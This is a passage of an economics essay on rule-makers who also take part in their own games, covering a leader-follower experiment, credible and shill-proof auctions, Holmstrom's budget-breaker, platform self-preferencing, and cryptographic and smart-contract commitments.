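| 60 | Both | Leader only | Both | Both |

The prediction for 30 pence depends on the follower not knowing B's value. When he sees the leader choose B, he can infer only that it is worth 30 or 60, an average of 45, so he copies her. She foresees this and chooses B at 30 because she will get 60 instead of 40. If he knew the value was 30, he would take the 40 for himself, and so would she.

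A follower might also copy the leader out of fairness or gratitude. When only the leader knows the value, this looks the same as copying to act on what the leader knows, so the experiment also needed versions in which both players knew the value. A follower who already knows that the value is 30 pence has just as much reason to return a favour, but nothing left to learn from the leader. Earlier experiments had produced conflicting results on whether leading has any effect under full information.

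The participants were 192 students at the University of Nottingham. Each version had 48 students, in four sessions of twelve. They kept the same role for 18 rounds and changed partners at random, never playing the same person twice in a row. Every session used the same sequence of values. They earned £11.52 on average.

When only the leader knew the value, showing her choice to the follower raised the average number of B choices per session from 76.75 to 117.25. The pairs would have done best with 148. All four sessions in which followers saw the leader's choice had more B choices than any of the four in which they did not. Followers copied a choice of B 80.6% of the time and a choice of A 92.2% of the time. At a value of 30 pence, the share of leaders who chose B rose from 15% when the choice was hidden to 75% when followers saw it.

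These leaders judged their followers well. Choosing B at 30 pence pays if it raises the chance that the follower also chooses B by at least 33.3 percentage points, and it raised that chance by 72.8 points. When both players knew the value, however, letting the follower see the leader's choice had no effect on total contributions or earnings. Potters and colleagues conclude that leaders in their setting succeeded because their choices gave followers information, not because followers felt obliged to return a kindness. The participants were strangers who met briefly and anonymously, so the experiment is weaker evidence about teams whose members know one another.

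### The instrument that was missing

Each of these authorities acted inside the game because it could not change the other players' payoffs directly. The government with a public firm could not set the price or subsidise output. In the first example, a subsidy of 4 per unit would have led two private firms to make 4 units each, with no public firm. But it would have cost the government 32 and raised each firm's profit to 24, compared with the 8 that the private firm earns under the shortfall rule. The traffic authority could not charge a toll, which could have achieved the optimum on the chain of bridges, where controlling vehicles does not.

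The team has no payment that gives each member the full value of his effort. The leader's need to convince the follower of what she knows partly makes up for this, because it leads her to work harder than she otherwise would. If she could prove what she knows, the team's average payoff would fall from 7.87 to 7.5.

The three also differ in how much the other players have to take on trust. The leader has already done the work when the follower decides. The traffic authority on the two roads would leave its vehicles where they are even if it could move them, because sending more down the narrow road would raise the average time or, at the optimum, leave it unchanged. The public firm, however, has to be trusted to keep a promise. It has promised to make 5 units if the private firm makes 3 instead of 4, although its marginal cost would then be 5 and the price only 4. It would rather make 4.5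 units, which would give a higher total surplus, so a private firm that expects it to break the promise has a reason to cut output.

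## Whether players can trust a rule-maker who plays

A private firm that doubts the public firm's promise can check later how much the public firm produced, but bidders in a sealed auction usually can't check whether the seller followed her own rule. Suppose a seller runs a second-price auction and receives bids of 10 and 6. The winner should pay 6, but she tells him that the other bid was 9.9 and charges him that. He knows only his bid, the price and that he won, all of which fits an honest auction in which somebody else bid 9.9.

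Akbarpour and Li (2020), in *Credible Auctions*, quote a Connecticut auctioneer who admitted charging an elderly customer his full bid on every lot, even when it was considerably higher than the next bid. The customer trusted the firm and had sent in high bids by post. A bidder who expects this will bid less than the object is worth to him, so the seller loses the honest bidding that makes a second-price auction attractive.

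### Cheating that no bidder can detect

In Akbarpour and Li's model, the seller talks to each bidder privately. She promises to follow certain rules and can break them only in ways that no single bidder would notice. Akbarpour and Li call a departure from the rules *safe* if everything each bidder hears, together with his own result and price, could have occurred in an honest auction where his rivals had different values. An auction is *credible* if the seller expects to earn at least as much by following the rules as by any safe departure.

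This gives the seller some power to commit, but less than a mechanism designer has. She can't charge 12 to a winner who bid 10, but she can lie during the auction as well as at the end. For example, an agent who passes a seller's price on to a buyer for a 10% commission can quote the buyer a higher price and keep the difference without either side knowing.

Akbarpour and Li then ask which optimal auctions, those that earn the most revenue possible, are credible. An auction is *static* if each bidder acts only once, knowing nothing of what the others have done, and *strategy-proof* if each bidder has a dominant strategy. Their trilemma is that no optimal auction can be credible, static and strategy-proof at once.

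| Auction, with the best reserve price | Static | Strategy-proof | Credible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second-price | Yes | Yes | No |
| First-price | Yes | No | Yes |
| Ascending | No | Yes | Yes |

Each format in the table is the only one with its pair of properties if bidders' values are independent and come from the same distribution, Myerson's c(t) rises with t, and only the winner pays. For the ascending auction, the result also requires some technical conditions.

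A first-price auction is credible because the winner pays his own bid. If the seller breaks the rules in a way no bidder can detect and still sells the object, she must charge some bidder what he bid, and following the rules already earns her the highest bid. Akbarpour and Li prove that in any credible auction, a bidder who might win without hearing from the seller again must know exactly what he will pay. If the same bid could lead to two different prices, the seller would always charge the higher one.

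The revelation principle is a poor guide here because the seller learns every bidder's value in a direct mechanism. If the winner's price depends on the other bidders' reports, she can misstate those reports.

### Why the seller lets an ascending auction end

In an ascending auction, the price rises until only one bidder remains. Auctioneers can invent bids here too, known in the trade as "chandelier bids". Suppose two bidders' values are equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, so the best reserve price is 1/2. When one drops out at 0.6, the other buys at that price under the rules.

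The seller could pretend that the first bidder is still in and let the price rise to 0.7. She knows only that the remaining bidder's value lies between 0.6 and 1, so he would stay with probability 3/4. She would expect 0.75 × 0.7 = 0.525, which is less than the 0.6 she can get for certain. Pushing the price higher would be worse. The ascending auction ends before she learns how much more he would pay. In a sealed second-price auction she would see his bid, so if his value were 0.9, she could charge him 0.89.

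The reserve price matters to this argument. Suppose the seller had set no reserve and the first bidder dropped out at 0.2. Pushing the price to 0.5 would succeed with probability 5/8 and earn her 0.3125 on average, more than the 0.2 she would get by following the rules, so she would cheat. Akbarpour and Li's general proof also relies on the reserve, which makes the auction earn the most possible. Whatever safe departure the seller makes, a bidder's best strategy is still to stay in until the price reaches his value. If a departure raised her revenue, she could therefore announce it openly as a new auction and earn more than the original, which contradicts the original earning the most possible.

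Cheating also becomes harder for the seller when bidders share information, because the seller then needs one account that all of them will believe. If everyone announced their bids in public, the seller would have to follow the rules. Akbarpour and Li cite a 2017 report that some online advertising auctioneers raised the minimum price after the bids had arrived. The practice continued because neither the website selling the space nor the advertiser buying it could see all the data.

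### A seller whose cost is secret

Even a first-price auction stops being credible if the seller has private information about her own cost. *Dynamic Threats to Credible Auctions* (Banchio, Skrzypacz and Yang, 2025) gives an example with two bidders, each of whom values the object at 1 or 2 with equal probability. The seller's cost is either 0 or 0.7. If her cost is 0, she should set a reserve of 1 and accept bids of 1 or 5/3. If it is 0.7, she should set a reserve of 2.

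Suppose the seller's cost is 0 and the first bidder offers 5/3. If she follows the rules, she gets 5/3, or about 1.67, whatever the second bidder does. She can instead tell the second bidder that the reserve is 2, as it would be if her cost were 0.7. If he has the high value, he pays 2. Otherwise she sells to the first bidder for 5/3. On average she gets 1.83. Neither bidder can detect that she broke the rules, because neither knows her cost. A first bidder who expects her to use his offer this way will offer less.

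Banchio and colleagues prove that with a range of possible costs, no static auction is both optimal and credible. The ascending auction is still both. A seller who has heard that one bidder will pay a certain price does best to ask the other to beat it and then let the two compete, which is what the rules require. A descending auction, in which the price falls until somebody accepts it, can lack credibility because, if the earlier bidders have declined, the seller may want to cut the reserve for the last one, who doesn't know he is last.

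A public announcement of the reserve price is enough to restore the first-price auction, because the seller can't then quote each bidder a different one. Banchio and colleagues note that she may still strike a deal with one bidder before the announcement.

### Sellers who bid in their own auctions

A seller can also bid in her own auction under another name, which economists call *shill bidding*. *Shill-Proof Auctions* (Komo, Kominers and Roughgarden, 2024) reports that eBay forbids it but that an earlier study classed nearly 10% of bidders on eBay Motors as shills. The conditions of sale at Christie's in New York let the auctioneer "move the bidding backwards or forwards" at his or her discretion.

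Komo and colleagues call an auction *weakly shill-proof* if the seller can't expect to gain from fake bids in equilibrium, and *strongly shill-proof* if she couldn't gain from them even if she knew every bidder's value. The ascending auction with the best reserve is only weakly shill-proof, because a seller who knew that the last bidder would pay up to 0.9 would use fake bids to raise the price to just below 0.9. The descending auction with the best reserve is strongly shill-proof, because any fake bid ends the auction at once and leaves the seller with her own object. If everyone can see the bids, it's the only optimal auction that is strongly shill-proof. But its bidders have to guess how long to wait, so they have no simple honest strategy.

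Fake bids can raise the seller's revenue in an ascending auction when she can tell the bidders apart, a case Graham, Marshall and Richard studied in 1990. Suppose a dealer's value is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 2, and a collector's anywhere from 0 to 1. If the collector drops out at 0.6, the seller can sell to the dealer at that price, or she can place fake bids up to 1, which the dealer will pay with probability 5/7, for an average revenue of 0.71. If the dealer drops out at 0.6 instead, she does better to sell to the collector at that price. A single reserve price announced at the start can't depend on which bidder drops out first.

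Wang, Dinlersoz and Bag (2000) show in *More on phantom bidding* that total welfare may rise or fall when an auctioneer switches from a fixed reserve price to fake bids, and that buyers gain whenever welfare rises.

### When buyers expect a fake bidder

Buyers who expect the seller to bid against them may not come. Lamy (2010), in *Upping the ante*, studies auctions in which buyers must pay to attend and inspect the object before they know what it is worth to them. The seller would like to attract them by promising a low reserve, then effectively raise it by bidding against them once they have arrived.

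His equations give striking results even with only three potential buyers. Suppose attending costs each buyer 0.1, and each will turn out to value the object at somewhere between 0 and 1. The seller, to whom the object is worth nothing, promises a second-price auction without a reserve, but she can secretly bid 1/2 herself at no cost.

| | Chance that each buyer attends | Average attendance | Seller's average revenue |
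|---|---|---|---|
| She doesn't bid, and buyers know it | 0.91 | 2.7 | 0.45 |
| She bids, and buyers don't expect it | 0.91 | 2.7 | 0.50 |
| She bids, and buyers expect it | 0.32 | 1.0 | 0.21 |

Once the buyers are in the room, a fake bid raises the seller's revenue by about 0.05. But the buyers foresee this, and she earns less than half of what she would have if she could not bid.

If hiring a fake bidder costs the seller something, a higher announced reserve price can attract more buyers, because it leaves her less to gain from a fake bid and buyers can believe she won't make one. When attending is expensive, she may do better to drop the auction and post a price. Some buyers pay for protection instead. Lamy describes an Australian firm that bids on behalf of house buyers, charges a 1% fee if they win, and claims it can spot the seller's fake bidders.

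When each bidder's estimate of the object's value depends partly on what the others know, a second-price auction normally earns more than a first-price one, because the price reflects other people's information. *The Shill Bidding Effect versus the Linkage Principle* shows that the seller's ability to bid works against this advantage, since a high rival bid may be hers. *The Effect of Shill Bidding upon Prices* (Kosmopoulou and De Silva, 2007) reports results from laboratory auctions for an object with the same value to everyone. They were consistent with the prediction that profits fall on average when bidders know the seller may take part.

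Lamy also considers the best excuse for the practice, which is that a seller may learn only during the sale what the object is worth to her. Suppose it is worth 5 to her, and the two highest values among the bidders are 7 and 4. If she has to sell, she gets only 4. If she may cancel the sale, she keeps an object that the top bidder values more. If she may bid, she will push the price above 5 and may lose the sale. Lamy would let her cancel but also let the last bidder jump from 4 to 5. If everyone can see her value by then, the object always goes to the person who values it most.

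### An outsider who holds the penalty

The losses in these auctions suggest keeping the rule-maker out of the game. In 1982 Bengt Holmstrom made a well-known case for an outsider, which *Moral hazard in teams* (Border 2004) sets out in detail. It concerns a team whose members can observe only their total output, not one another's effort, and have to decide how to share what they earn.

Suppose two people work together, each unit of effort by either of them earns 4, and an effort of e costs the person who makes it e²/2. The team does best when each makes an effort of 4, which earns 32 and leaves 16 after costs. But if they share the earnings equally, each receives only 2 for an extra unit of effort, so each chooses an effort of 2. They then earn 16, which leaves 12 after costs.

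Other ways of sharing don't solve the problem. Let sᵢ(x) be member i's pay when the team earns x. For everyone to make the best effort, each member's pay must rise by the full amount he adds, so every sᵢ′(x) must equal 1. But if the members share exactly what they earn, their pay adds up to x, so the rates sᵢ′(x) must add up to 1. Two or more members can't satisfy both conditions.

Holmstrom's solution is to let some of the money leave the team. If the two members earn at least 32, they split it. If they earn less, an outsider takes everything. When one makes an effort of 4, the other gets 16 − 8 = 8 by doing the same and nothing by doing less, so both work. The outsider does no work and in this equilibrium receives nothing. Economists call this person a *budget-breaker*. The members couldn't easily hold the penalty themselves, because after a bad result they would rather share the money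 than destroy it. (The contract also has a bad equilibrium. If one member makes no effort, the other can't reach 32 at an acceptable cost.)

*The Moral Hazard of Budget-Breaking* (Eswaran and Kotwal, 1984) objects that the outsider has a moral hazard of her own, because she gains when the team fails. In the example, she could secretly offer one member 16 to cut his effort from 4 to 3.9. The team would then earn 31.6, all of it going to her, and she would keep 15.6 after paying him. He would end up with about 8.4 instead of 8. The other member would have worked for nothing, so a member who suspects such a deal won't work.

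Eswaran and Kotwal use this to explain why firms use supervisors much more often than budget-breakers, although a budget-breaker would save the cost of supervision. Somebody would have to watch the outsider, and somebody else would have to watch that person, as in Hurwicz's regress of guardians.

Later papers propose ways around the objection. Gaynor (1989), in *The presence of moral hazard in budget breaking*, works out when the outsider can cheat and designs a payment scheme that removes her incentive to do so. Rasmusen (1987), in *Moral Hazard in Risk-Averse Teams*, keeps the money inside the team. Under what he calls a "massacre" contract, a bad result means that every member but one is punished. If the spared member is chosen at random, each member's expected pay is the same as under equal shares, so the threat works only on people who dislike risk. Rasmusen finds that, among contracts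 that keep all the money in the team, this one achieves the best effort in the widest range of cases.

### Platforms that sell in their own markets

The company that runs an online marketplace sets the fees, decides the order in which products appear and sees everybody's sales. If it also sells there, it may gain when another seller does badly. Lawmakers could forbid it to sell there, or let it sell and regulate how it treats its rivals.

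In a simple example, a buyer values an inventive seller's product at 10 and ordinary versions from many other sellers at 6. The platform could offer its own version, worth 8 to the buyer. Nobody has production costs, and the platform charges other sellers a fixed commission of 1 per sale. Competition among the ordinary sellers brings their price down to 1, which leaves the buyer a surplus of 5.

| | Buyer gains | Inventive seller gains | Platform gains |
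|---|---|---|---|
| Platform may not sell | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Platform sells and shows every product | 7 | 2 | 1 |
| Platform sells and hides the inventive product | 5 | 0 | 3 |

When the platform stays out, the inventive seller can charge 5. When the platform competes openly, it is willing to cut its price to 1, because it would earn a commission of 1 if the inventive seller made the sale instead. The inventive seller then has to lower its price to 3, so the buyer gains. But the platform can earn 3 by hiding the better product and charging 3 for its own, which leaves the buyer no better off than if the platform were banned from selling.

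If the platform could also copy the inventive product perfectly, competition would drive the price down to 1 and leave the inventor nothing. A seller who expects this won't develop the product, so the result is the same as in the last row.

Andrei Hagiu, Tat-How Teh and Julian Wright reached a similar conclusion in 2022 with a fuller model, in which the platform also chooses its commission and buyers can go to sellers directly. They found that banning the platform from selling its own products often helps other sellers at the expense of buyers or total welfare, because those products hold down prices. Rules that stop the platform from copying inventive products or steering buyers away from them tend to do better than a ban, though they require someone to detect the steering, which a ban does not.

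The European Union's Digital Markets Act takes the second approach. It lets the largest platforms sell in their own markets but forbids them to rank their own products and services more favourably than similar ones from others. It also forbids them to use business users' non-public data to compete with those users. These duties have applied since March 2024. A year later, the European Commission told Alphabet, Google's parent company, that in its preliminary view Google Search was breaking the ranking rule.

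The American case over advertising technology concerns Google, an auctioneer with interests on several sides of the auction. Google runs the software that websites use to sell advertising space, an exchange that auctions the space, and tools for advertisers. For some years its exchange had access to the best price offered by rival exchanges before its own buyers had to beat it, an advantage known as "last look". If a rival's best offer was 5, a buyer on Google's exchange who would have paid 7 could win for slightly more than 5.

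In April 2025 a federal court in Virginia ruled that Google had illegally monopolised the markets for the websites' software and for the exchanges, and unlawfully tied the two together. The Justice Department then asked the court to make Google sell its exchange, while Google proposed changes to its conduct. This is the same choice as in the example, between removing the rule-maker from the game and regulating how it plays.

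### Bids that the seller cannot read

A *cryptographic commitment* is another way to deal with a seller who misreports bids. Each bidder sends a scrambled version of his bid that nobody else can read and that he can't later change. The bidders unlock their bids only after every bid has arrived, so the seller can't invent a bid of 9.9 in response to a bid of 10.

The seller can still submit many locked bids of her own and open only the useful ones. Suppose there is a single real bidder, who doesn't know he is alone, with a value anywhere from 0 to 1. The reserve price is 1/2, so an honest seller earns 0.25 on average. A dishonest seller submits fake bids of 0.51, 0.52 and so on up to 1. She waits for him to reveal his bid, opens her fake bids below it and pretends that the bidders who made the others never opened theirs. She earns about 0.37 on average.

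In 2020 Matheus Ferreira and Matthew Weinberg proposed to stop this by requiring a deposit with each locked bid. Anyone who fails to open their bid loses the deposit. In the example, a deposit of 1/2 per bid is enough to remove the gain. The forfeited money must not go back to the seller, because then she would lose nothing when her fake bidders are fined.

*Credibility Trilemma in Polymatroidal Service Markets* describes how far this solution reaches.

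This 2026 paper reports that Ferreira and Weinberg's auction is credible, strategy-proof and optimal as long as very high values are rare enough (technically, the distribution of values must be "strongly regular"). Without this limit, the possible gain from a hidden bid could exceed the deposit. The auction avoids Akbarpour and Li's trilemma because bidders act twice and the seller no longer controls all communication. The original version used a blockchain, a shared public record, to stop her from suppressing bids or showing different bidders different lists. Later work found that any channel that broadcasts to everyone is enough. An extension to sales with several winners keeps all three properties, but only for certain kinds of limit on who can win together.

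Another approach is to let the seller read the bids and then make her forget them. *Conditional Recall* (Schlegel and Sun, 2025) studies commitments to forget, which a program could carry out inside a secure part of a computer chip that even the machine's owner can't read. A seller who has verifiably forgotten the losing bids can't exploit them in the next sale. This works only if no hidden copy exists. Schlegel and Sun point out that researchers have broken into such chips by measuring how long operations take and which parts of memory they use.

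### Contracts in code

A *smart contract* is a program that carries out its own terms. Its author can often replace the program, so writing a rule into a smart contract does not always make the rule fixed. Thomas Brzustowski, Alkis Georgiadis-Harris and Balázs Szentes examined this weaker kind of commitment in 2023, for a seller who faces the Coase problem.

The buyer has either a high or a low value, say 3 or 1. In each period the seller decides whether to keep the existing contract or replace it. According to the Coase conjecture, a seller who can change her price very quickly should earn hardly more than 1. Brzustowski and his co-authors prove that with these contracts her profit stays above the low value by a margin that doesn't shrink to zero, however quickly she can act. Doval and Skreta's result that posted prices are best against a buyer with two possible values doesn't apply here,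 because it concerns mechanisms that expire at the end of each period.

Code can only control what it can detect and carry out. A program can reject a late bid or release a payment, but it can't detect whether a bidder is the seller's cousin, or whether the seller is offering a second copy of the object at a lower price elsewhere.

### What a rule gives away through use

Even a rule-maker who never breaks her rule may be unable to keep exploiting what she knows. In *Calibrated Mechanism Design*, Doval and Smolin (2026) study a designer who is fully committed to her rule, but whose players learn her secret by using the same mechanism repeatedly.

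In their example, demand for a good is equally likely to be low or high, and only the seller knows which. A buyer values the good at 1/2 or 1. The higher value has probability 1/3 when demand is low and 2/3 when it is high. The seller gives the good away when demand is low and charges 1.5 when it is high, whatever the buyer reports.

A buyer who uses this mechanism once is willing to accept it because he expects to pay exactly what the good is worth to him. If he values it at 1, he thinks demand is high with probability 2/3 and expects to pay 1. If he values it at 1/2, he thinks demand is high with probability 1/3 and expects to pay 1/2. The seller therefore captures the whole value of the good, 0.75 on average.

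After one purchase, the buyer knows the state of demand. He keeps coming back for the free good if demand is low and never returns if it is high. Doval and Smolin prove that when the secret doesn't affect what the good is worth to the players, a designer in this position can do no better than the best mechanism for players who already know the secret. Here that mechanism charges 1/2 when demand is low and 1 when it is high, earning 0.58 on average. In settings with money, like this one, the seller couldn't do better by making the terms depend on the buyer's whole history of reports and purchases.
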